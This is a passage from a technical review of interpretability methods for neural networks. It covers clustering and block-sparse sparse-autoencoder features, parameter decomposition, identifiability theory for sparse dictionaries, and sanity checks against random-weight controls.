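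Dilution may also explain some of the poor results from steering. Raising one latent moves an activation in a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dilution also helps explain why latents vary between training runs, because there are many equally good ways to divide the same curve.

### Clustering latents by joint firing

If the pieces of a curve are already in the dictionary, it should be possible to reassemble them. Goodfire's pipeline does this without any labelled concepts:

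1. Train a sparse autoencoder and run text through the model. In the main example, the dictionary had 32,768 latents, of which an average of 64 fired on each token.
2. Reduce each latent's value to *s* = 1 if it fires and *s* = −1 if it doesn't.
3. Estimate how strongly the firing of each latent depends on that of every other, using a model from physics called the Ising model.
4. Sort the latents into clusters with strong dependencies inside them, using a standard method for finding communities in networks.
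5. Check whether a few dimensions account for most of the variation in each cluster's values. If so, project the activations onto the space that the cluster's directions span, and look at the shape.

The third step needs some explanation. The Ising model gives each pattern of firing a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* fires overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures the dependence between latents *i* and *j* once all the others are held fixed, and it is zero if there is none. An ordinary correlation would also pick up indirect links. Latents for "Tuesday" and "invoice" might fire together only because both occur in business emails, and a latent for business emails would account for the connection.

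The clustering ignores the sign of the couplings, because either sign suggests that the latents belong together. Under compact capture, the latents for a curve fire together, so their couplings are positive, but under shattering each latent excludes the others, so the couplings are strongly negative. The latents' directions are a poor guide to grouping, because latents for opposite ends of a curve needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and found that the couplings separated the concepts clearly but cosine similarity did not. The probability that one latent fires given that another does is a simpler measure, and it worked about as well as the couplings.

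The pipeline recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate clusters. It also found a shape that nobody had been looking for, which seems to represent the degree of measurement error or imprecision in scientific text. The evidence for this shape is weaker because the steering experiments covered only temperature, age, years, colours and days.

The method suits the clean clusters that shattering and compact capture produce, but real dictionaries show dilution, which produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings without clear boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after the fact "possible but unreliable" and regard it as a workaround until better methods exist.

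### Learning blocks directly

The alternative is to build multidimensional units into the training. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into *blocks* of a few directions each and applies the sparsity rule to whole blocks. Its *block-sparse featurizers* compute a vector of a few values for each block, keep the *k* vectors with the largest norms and set the rest to zero.

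Suppose one block has the values (3, −4) and another has (4, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4, so with *k* = 1 the autoencoder keeps both values of the first block. An ordinary TopK autoencoder with a ReLU would discard the −4 and keep only the 4 from the second block. Blocks have to allow negative values, because a ReLU would confine each block to one corner of its subspace and cut off most of a circle.

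The length of a block's contribution indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its position within the block indicates which version of the concept it is. The axes of a block are arbitrary, since rotating them doesn't change the reconstruction. To interpret a block, researchers find the directions along which its contributions vary most and look at what changes along them.

Blocks also take fewer bits to describe. Specifying which ten of 1,000 three-direction blocks are active takes about 78 bits. An ordinary dictionary with the same 3,000 directions, 30 of them active, needs about 239 bits. Fel and colleagues compared full descriptions, including the values and the leftover error, on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block still effectively used only about three.

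Fel and colleagues also applied the method to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, as does each latent of a sparse autoencoder, but one block found by the method stayed active through all 360 degrees. Most of the block's variation repeated every 360 degrees, but 18% of it repeated every 180 degrees, which would explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

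On synthetic data where the true shapes were known, the blocks reproduced 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. Of two other methods, SMixAE reached 71% and MFA, which assumes that each activation comes from a single subspace rather than a sum of several, reached 38%. Fel and colleagues raised both above 80% by making them more like their own method. The data matched the assumptions behind blocks exactly, so good results were to be expected.

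*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested both approaches on samples that each combined four features from a set of 64 straight and 64 curved ones. The best block for each feature reproduced 77% of its variance on average. Single latents reproduced 36%, and clustering them after training raised this to between 60% and 65%. When some features tended to occur together, clustering fell to between 41% and 59%, while blocks stayed at 77%. These results favour learning the blocks during training, although none of the clustering methods tested was Goodfire's.

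The blocks still split some shapes, nearly always into two halves at right angles. Every feature ended up in a single block in at least one of ten runs with different random seeds, but many of the curved features split in some runs and not in others. Using exactly as many blocks as features didn't help. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete for the same feature, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on the harder data.

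Fixing the block size also caused problems, because some three-dimensional blocks absorbed up to three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training did not sort the features into blocks of the right size under any of the four selection rules they tried. In real vision models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks. Fel and colleagues also tested their method only on vision models, so it is unclear how well blocks work for language models.

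### Decomposing the weights

Clusters and blocks describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition instead breaks up the weights that perform the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the current version, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). It follows attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), whose components were each as large as the whole network, and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested SPD on toy models, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended it to small transformers.

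VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of *rank-one* matrices, called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + …

For an incoming activation *a*, subcomponent *c* contributes *U*_c (*V*_c · *a*) to the output. *V*_c determines what the subcomponent responds to, and *U*_c determines the direction of its contribution. For example, if *V*_c = (1, 0) and *U*_c = (0, 2), the subcomponent adds twice the activation's first entry to the output's second entry. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can represent computations in superposition.

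Any matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, so VPD imposes four requirements:

- **Faithfulness to the parameters.** The pieces must add up to the original weights. A leftover term makes up any difference, and a penalty keeps it small.
- **Minimality.** As few subcomponents as possible should matter on any one input. A second network estimates the *causal importance* *g* of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1, and training pushes these values down.
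- **Mechanistic faithfulness.** The output must stay roughly the same when someone removes unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly and in any combination.
- **Simplicity.** Without this requirement, the entire network could count as one component. The rank-one form limits how much a subcomponent can do, and a further penalty makes one that matters on half of all tokens cost more than two that each matter on a quarter.

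Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest of these to enforce. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by *m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 stays fully on, while one with *g* = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The output should match the original model's for every choice of *r*, but there are far too many choices to check. SPD draws *r* at random. VPD also runs an adversarial search, using gradient ascent to look for the values of *r* that change the output most, and trains the subcomponents to match the original output even at those values. When Bushnaq and colleagues left this search out of training, running it on the trained subcomponents could find values of *r* that made the predictions worse than random guesses.

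Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once is too weak a test, because a decomposition unrelated to how the network works can pass it. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a lookup table with one component for each passage in the training data. Each component is chosen to reproduce the model's output on its own passage and is labelled unimportant everywhere else. This decomposition passes the weaker test perfectly, but it fails the stronger test, which requires every combination to work, because switching on components that belong to other passages ruins the output.

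The test can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive computations add small amounts of interference that mostly cancel out. An unrestricted search could remove all the negative interference and keep all the positive, which would change the output even if the decomposition were good. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same *r* to every passage in a batch. They don't claim to know how much robustness is enough.

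### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allocated 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and on average 205 mattered at each token.

The model's prediction loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent fully on, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. With only the important subcomponents on, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The important subcomponents alone therefore leave out much of what the model learned after that point.

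The adversarial results are a more serious problem. The divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8. So removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents does more harm than replacing the model with uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable.

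Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to "it". To compare interpretability across methods, the researchers showed a language model several passages where a subcomponent mattered and one where it didn't, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. They ran the same test on *transcoders*, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP block's output from its input. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than ones trained on the model's final output, but only after the researchers dropped causal importances below 0.1. They argue that this cutoff is justified because it barely affects the model's loss. Some subcomponents also seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activation pointed along *V* or against it.

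VPD's clearest advantage over dictionaries is that it is less prone to feature splitting. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count they used for this test, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Mechanistic faithfulness explains the difference, because if VPD split one computation into many narrow copies, the adversarial search could switch several on at once and make the output too large. The stable count removes much of the arbitrariness in choosing a dictionary size. It doesn't establish consistency across seeds, because two runs could each settle on 7,000 subcomponents and still divide the weights differently.

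VPD can also decompose attention layers, where dictionaries have had less success. An attention layer uses several parallel units, called heads, to determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. In one layer, a single pair of subcomponents accounted for attention to recent tokens across several heads. Studying the heads one by one would have revealed only fragments of this behavior.

To test practical use, the researchers rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". On general text, the edit had fewer side effects than LoRA fine-tuning on 10 examples but more than fine-tuning on 947. They describe the example as cherry-picked.

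### Choosing the unit

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes an extraction method as a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured. On that view, a researcher should know in advance what evidence would count against the unit she has chosen.

| Unit | What it presupposes | What it costs | What would count against it |
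|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent | Concepts are separate directions that add up | One dictionary | Several latents cover neighbouring values of one quantity |
| Cluster of latents | Latents for one concept affect each other's chances of firing | A dictionary, plus an estimate for each pair of latents | Clusters share a topic but span no simple shape |
| Block | Each concept fits in a small subspace, and the subspaces add up | A choice of block size and number of active blocks | Blocks use only one dimension, merge unrelated concepts or split one concept |
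| Rank-one subcomponent | Each input depends on a small part of the weights | A large second network and repeated adversarial search | Removing unimportant subcomponents changes the output |

These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Clustering a dictionary of 32,768 latents takes a lot because there are more than 500 million pairs. VPD takes even more. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the network that estimates causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. The method may therefore require too much computation to be practical for a model with billions of parameters.

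The right kind of candidate also depends on the researcher's purpose. A single latent for extreme heat may be enough to find passages about heatwaves. Changing the temperature a model represents without disturbing anything else requires the whole curve, and therefore a cluster or a block. Finding out which weights turn "95 degrees" into "hot" requires a decomposition of the weights, and an adversarial test on passages about the weather would show whether the decomposition is reliable for such passages.

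A fairly direct way to choose between single directions and blocks is to train dictionaries with blocks of one, two, four and eight directions on the same activations and compare the total length of the descriptions at equal accuracy. If blocks of one direction give the shortest descriptions, the extra dimensions are unnecessary. For DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions worked best, perhaps because images show a three-dimensional world, and the best size could well be different for a language model.

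## When extraction can recover the features that are there

All the methods described so far return a decomposition of any network, whether or not the network has natural parts. Even when a network does build its activations from a fixed set of features, a researcher can hope to recover them only if no other set would fit the same activations equally well. A decomposition is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions allow no other, except by reordering or rescaling its latents.

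A small example shows how identifiability can fail. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents "legal text" along (1, 0) and "formal tone" along (0, 1), and every passage in the training text has both properties, each with a strength between 1 and 2. A passage with strengths 2 and 1 has the activation (2, 1). Now rotate both directions by about 16 degrees, to (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96). The new pair reconstructs the activation exactly, with the values 2.2 and 0.4:

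2.2 × (0.96, 0.28) + 0.4 × (−0.28, 0.96) = (2, 1).

This works for every passage in the text, and both values are always positive, so the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active latents. An L1 penalty, however, favours the wrong dictionary. If the two strengths have the same average, the rotated values add up to 4% less.

### How sparsity removes the freedom

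If the data also includes a legal but informal passage, with the activation (2, 0), the original dictionary needs one latent to represent it. The rotated dictionary would need the values 1.92 and −0.56, and a ReLU rules out the negative value. Even if negative values were allowed, the rotated dictionary would use two latents instead of one. Sparsity therefore favors the original dictionary here, but only because the two features sometimes occur separately.

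The same idea works with more features per input. Suppose each input has exactly two. Formal legal passages fill one plane in activation space, legal passages that contain Latin fill another, and the two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for legal text. A dictionary that uses two latents per input has to reproduce both planes, so it needs a latent along that line.

The planes help only if the dictionary's own directions don't create new ambiguities. The usual condition is that the dictionary's *spark* is greater than 2*k*. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, so that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. Under this condition, every activation has at most one exact reconstruction from *k* or fewer latents. If two different sets of latent values gave the same activation, their difference would give zero and involve at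 most 2*k* latents. Then 2*k* or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but the three together are not. Each reconstruction is unique if only one latent may be active, but if two may be active, the activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third latent alone or from the first two together. A dictionary with latents for legal text, Latin and "legal Latin" has the same problem if the "legal Latin" direction lies in the plane of the other two.

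Any *d* + 1 directions in *d* dimensions are linearly dependent, so the condition can hold only if *k* is at most *d*/2. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the limit is 384 active latents, well above the usual values of *k*. But this is only an upper limit, and the spark could be as low as 2 if two latents point in opposite directions. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so in practice it can't be checked for a large dictionary. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a TopK autoencoder with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error would satisfy the condition automatically, but real dictionaries always leave some error.

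Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, partly explain why a classifier's activations would have this structure. They assume that the labels depend on sparse underlying variables through a linear compression whose spark is greater than 2*k*. They prove that if the network has enough dimensions, perfect training produces a representation from which sparse decoding can recover the variables. If it has too few, the best representation is generally nonlinear, so fixed directions are the wrong thing to look for.

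### The atomic theory

The most ambitious attempt to apply such results to language models is by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the model's representation of every input exactly equals a weighted sum of fixed directions. There are *M* directions, each with a feature that gives its weight. The weights are never negative, and at most *K* of them are nonzero on any one input. The directions must also satisfy a stronger version of the spark condition, under which a weighted sum of up to 2*K* of them can neither cancel nor come close to cancelling. Peng and colleagues call the features and their directions *atoms*.

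Their first theorem concerns dictionaries that reproduce the representations exactly. It assumes that the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of *K* atoms occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths. Every exact dictionary must then use at least *K* latents on some input. One with fewer than *M* latents in total must use at least 2*K* of them on some input. One with exactly *M* latents and at most *K* per input must be the atomic dictionary. The theorem does not cover dictionaries that have more than *M* latents and also use more than *K* on some input.

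Peng and colleagues explain the result with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which describes the scene in one word instead of two. But describing a tree on its own would then take both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", and a sidewalk on its own would need another new word. The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" cover all three scenes with at most two words each. If the person never saw one without the other, "sidewalktree" would work well, which is the same ambiguity as in the example of legal and formal passages.

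In practice nobody knows *M*, and dictionaries are probably much too small. The second theorem, the *recovery principle*, deals with this case. It considers a dictionary of *m* < *M* latents, with *K* active per input, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. Then the dictionary approximately recovers every atom for which

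*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*),

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*. So larger dictionaries should recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The richness requirement is weaker here. Any two atoms have to occur apart often enough, but not every combination has to occur.

If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of *m*, so making the dictionary 32 times as large raises that number less than sixfold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a far larger share of the atoms than is guaranteed. They checked the theorems with the proof assistant Lean, so the remaining uncertainty is whether real models satisfy the assumptions.

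### Parents, children and the strength of a feature

Some features occur only when another feature does. Every patent is a legal text, for example, so "patent" never occurs without "legal text". The third theorem extends the recovery principle to such parent-child pairs. Whether absorption occurs depends on how strongly each feature is present.

Let the parent have direction *p* and strength *s*, and the child direction *c* and strength *t*. Then

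*sp* + *tc* = (*s* − *t*)*p* + *t*(*p* + *c*).

The right-hand side describes a dictionary in which the child's latent includes part of the parent's direction. If *s* and *t* are always equal when the child is present, the parent's latent is zero on every patent, which is absorption. If *t* is sometimes larger than *s*, the parent's latent would have to be negative, which the autoencoder doesn't allow. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths vary freely, so their theorem excludes this form of absorption. It isn't obvious that the strengths vary freely for a yes-or-no property such as being a patent.

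Even under this assumption, the theorem recovers only the inputs on which the parent and child are active, not the child's direction. Subtracting some of *p* from *c* and raising the parent's value to compensate changes the child's direction without changing when either latent fires.

### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, that dictionaries trained on different text will share latents, and that large enough dictionaries will contain both parent and child latents. The first and third predictions go against the usual view that latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow.

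To test them, Peng and colleagues used Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million texts, in nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents, raising *k* from 32 to 128 as the size increased. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one partner.

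In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. The shares were lower at other sizes. At 32,768 latents they were 49% and 39%, even though those latents needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

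For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four parts of it, such as the datasets based on Wikipedia and those that were not. Any two of these dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal components fitted to the same collections shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%, so similar text alone doesn't make every method agree. But principal components are an easy comparison, because they depend on the overall pattern of variance, which changes from one collection to another. Cluster centres might have been a harder test.

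For the third, Peng and colleagues took labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. For each category, they chose the best single latent on half of the data and tested it on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average recovery was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Sometimes a parent disappeared and came back. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words that activated the broad latent for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries.

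| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048, separate latents had taken over most of the words in the last three columns. At 131,072, there were latents for the two-letter beginnings as well as one for the letter.

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by supposing that small dictionaries learn *molecules*, which are mixtures of atoms. For example, if the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", the best single latent is mostly "pet" with a little of the other two, and it fires on all pets. The best two latents are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither fires on pets in general. A dictionary with three latents can hold the atoms themselves. The same mechanism would explain polysemantic latents. One latent in a dictionary of size 4,096 fired both on mathematical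 transformations and on questions about the Transformers films. Most of its direction came from a few latents of the largest dictionary, including one for the word "transform" and one for the films.

This account has two problems. In the simplest version of the example, where every strength is 1, two latents already reconstruct cats and dogs perfectly, with one latent active per input instead of two. A third latent helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, so the account again depends on that assumption. The second problem is that the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same *k* as the largest. The parent may therefore have come back because more latents could fire, not because the dictionary was larger. The theory allows for this, since it requires a suitable *k*, but this possibility makes the return of lost parents weaker evidence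 than it first appears.

### An objective that rules out hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about large dictionaries. He studies what optimal solutions to the older objective, squared error plus an L1 penalty, must look like for any data. He shows that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires only when another latent with a different direction also fires. It therefore can't have both a "patent" latent that fires on all patents and a "legal text" latent that fires on all legal text. It can split "legal text" into mutually exclusive kinds, or keep a "legal text" latent that fires on every legal text except patents. Dorrell regards the second outcome, absorption, as a case of splitting in which one subtype is "none of the other subtypes".

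Adding latents does not recover the parent feature either. The L1 penalty is lower for one latent that points in the direction of an activation than for two perpendicular latents that add up to it, and this same difference favours absorption. With unlimited latents, an optimal solution gives each data point its own latent, except that points in the same direction from a common centre can share one.

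Most of the disagreement between the two accounts is about objectives rather than networks. An L1 penalty always rewards replacing two latents with one. TopK rewards this only when *k* is too small for everything that needs to fire, because saving a latent on one feature then frees it for another. This would explain why the dip for the letter "a" disappeared at *k* = 128. A researcher therefore can't conclude from a split latent that the network lacks a broader feature.

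Dorrell also checked his condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 frequently active latents, he found no violating pair on the kind of text the autoencoder was trained on. Violations appeared when he ran the same autoencoder on French, German or computer code. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words was active every time a certain grammatical latent was. The training objective would produce an absence of strict hierarchies on the training text from almost any network. Peng and colleagues did extract 114,762 parent–child pairs from their largest Gemini dictionary, but they used TopK, and they counted a pair when the parent was active on most, but not necessarily all, of the child's inputs.

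### Accurate reconstructions with the wrong features

An autoencoder can also fail when the features have no hierarchy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. With strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features nearly cancel. The autoencoder reconstructs this perfectly with the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the third feature is missing and the second, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together.

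In this example, the second and third features form an opposed pair like *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, with a spark of 2, so the network had already lost the information when it stored them. The autoencoder didn't really cause the failure.

In other cases the information is present but training fails to recover it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse an approximate loss that covers autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders. They show that when there are more latents than features, many solutions have zero loss, and some of these contain none of the true features. Their approximation requires that on average at most one feature is active per input. Real dictionaries use dozens of latents per token, so the result shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

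Training can also stop at a solution that isn't the best. In an example by Tang and colleagues, two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one latent may fire at a time. The first latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second never fires. The total loss is 1, and a perfect dictionary would bring it to 0. Yet no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the loss, and the dead latent receives no gradient. This helps explain why restarting dead latents works.

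Tang and colleagues' remedy is to fix some latents to known feature directions, and they report much better recovery with it. But this requires knowing some directions in advance, and part of the reason for extracting features is to avoid needing that knowledge.

### Three obstacles and a partial remedy

Nobody knows a real model's true features, so researchers can't compare a dictionary with them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore uses a weaker definition of identifiability, which requires separate training runs on unlimited data to give nearly the same directions and latent values. A method that fails this test can't be recovering the true features reliably, but one that passes might still find the same wrong features every time.

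They name three obstacles. Standard autoencoders allow only positive latent values, so a property that varies in both directions needs two opposite latents, which lowers the dictionary's spark to 2. Latents that fire together may have nearly dependent directions, in which case small errors lead to very different latent values. The encoder is almost linear, but finding the best sparse values for an activation is a hard problem even when the dictionary is known.

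Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one that activates different latents on some inputs. Two researchers could therefore agree on the directions in such a dictionary and still disagree about which passages contain legal text.

They also prove that two runs must nearly agree if both have low enough reconstruction error, the directions of the latents active on any two inputs are far enough from linearly dependent, and the latents occur in varied combinations and strengths. Unlike the spark condition, the requirement on directions concerns only combinations that occur, so a researcher can estimate from data whether it holds.

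To meet these conditions, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative values, penalised nearly dependent directions, and replaced the single encoding step with five. With these changes, runs on synthetic data agreed almost perfectly. On the language model Pythia-160M, the latent values differed much less between runs than with ordinary TopK, but the directions and the sets of active latents agreed slightly less. The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error of any version, yet runs with it agreed less on every measure than runs that had the other two changes and a single-step encoder. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee more reproducible results. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of training the more complicated encoder.

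### What agreement with the predictions can establish

The atomic theory rests on assumptions that nobody has verified in a real model. One is exact sparsity, which allows no error, yet even the largest dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. The missing part might consist of rare atoms or have no sparse description at all. Nobody knows *K* either. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that *k* needn't match it exactly, but a *k* that was much too small did considerable harm.

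Richness is even harder to check. With 100,000 atoms and 32 active at a time, there are more than 10¹²⁴ possible combinations. The first theorem requires all of them to occur, but many would make no sense in any text. The recovery principle requires only that any two atoms sometimes occur separately, which is much more plausible, but testing even this directly would require knowing the atoms.

The recovery principle also assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Researchers can measure a trained dictionary's loss but not the lowest loss any dictionary of that size could reach, so they can't tell how far the trained one is from optimal. Tang and colleagues describe solutions where training stalls, which is a reason to doubt that it always gets close.

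Successful predictions are still some evidence for atoms. Latents could easily have persisted much less than they did, and should have if latents only ever split. But other explanations predict much the same results. Rare latents have fewer training examples, so they would be less stable even if there were no atoms. Two properties that nearly always occur together would produce the same merged latent in dictionary after dictionary, and that latent would look like an atom.

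The matching rule is also lenient. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so it matches either one at a threshold of 0.7. Even at 0.8, the strictest threshold Peng and colleagues tried, a 4-to-3 mixture can match its larger component. They also ran a useful second check by comparing when latents fire. By that measure, 60% of Gemini's latents and 66% of Nemotron's persisted at size 4,096.

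Shi and colleagues point out that a recognisable label is no evidence that a theorem's assumptions hold for the activations. A latent for "trade tariffs" may be easy to interpret whether it is an atom, a molecule or one piece of a curve. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on residual streams, where an activation belongs to one token in its context instead of a whole passage. The number of active features and the way parent and child strengths vary could both be quite different there.

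## Controls, causal tests and labels for a candidate feature

A dictionary for one layer can contain tens of thousands of latents, and many of them look meaningful in a list of the passages that activate them most strongly. To test which ones are features, a researcher can compare the dictionary with a control that has no real features to find, check whether the dictionary recovers known categories, and change a latent's value to measure the effect on the model's output. She should label a latent only after these tests, because a language model will write a plausible label for almost any latent, including latents from networks with random weights.

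### Networks with random weights

If a dictionary for an untrained network scores as well as one for a trained network, the score can't be evidence that a dictionary has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with *k* = 32 on five versions of the models:

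- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input);
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector every time a token occurred, so that "lease" never had the same embedding twice.

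A language model labelled 100 latents from each dictionary. In a test called *fuzzing*, the model then received passages with some tokens marked and used the latent's label to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was often similar too. The gap in scores was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Training the dictionaries on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference.

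The likely reason is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector. The latents from the randomised models included ones for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". Random weights can also preserve sparse structure already in the input. If the input is a sparse sum *Dz*, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse *z* but different directions. A dictionary could therefore recover real properties of the text that the network did not compute.

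*Token entropy*, which measures how evenly a latent's activation is spread over different tokens, did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. It is zero for a latent that fires on one token and two bits for one that fires equally on four. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in randomised ones. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that an average label score doesn't show whether a dictionary has found learned features, not that dictionaries fail to find them.

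A random-weights control can also support a method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in small groups of a model's raw dimensions, without a dictionary. Its average detection scores were between 0.76 and 0.84 for three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 for versions of them with random weights. The unsupervised search found only one candidate in the random models, and it fired on unrelated tokens, including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

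### Dictionaries with random parts

A researcher can randomise part of the dictionary instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this, but first used synthetic data to test whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has also found the right features. The paper generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

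When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Twenty wrong directions can add up to a fairly good approximation when there are so many to choose from in so few dimensions.

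Features of real text vary greatly in frequency, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with features that appeared in anywhere from about 6% of inputs to three in a million. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so missing the rare ones does little harm to the reconstruction.

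The synthetic features occur independently, unlike real ones, so Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best. At *k* = 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

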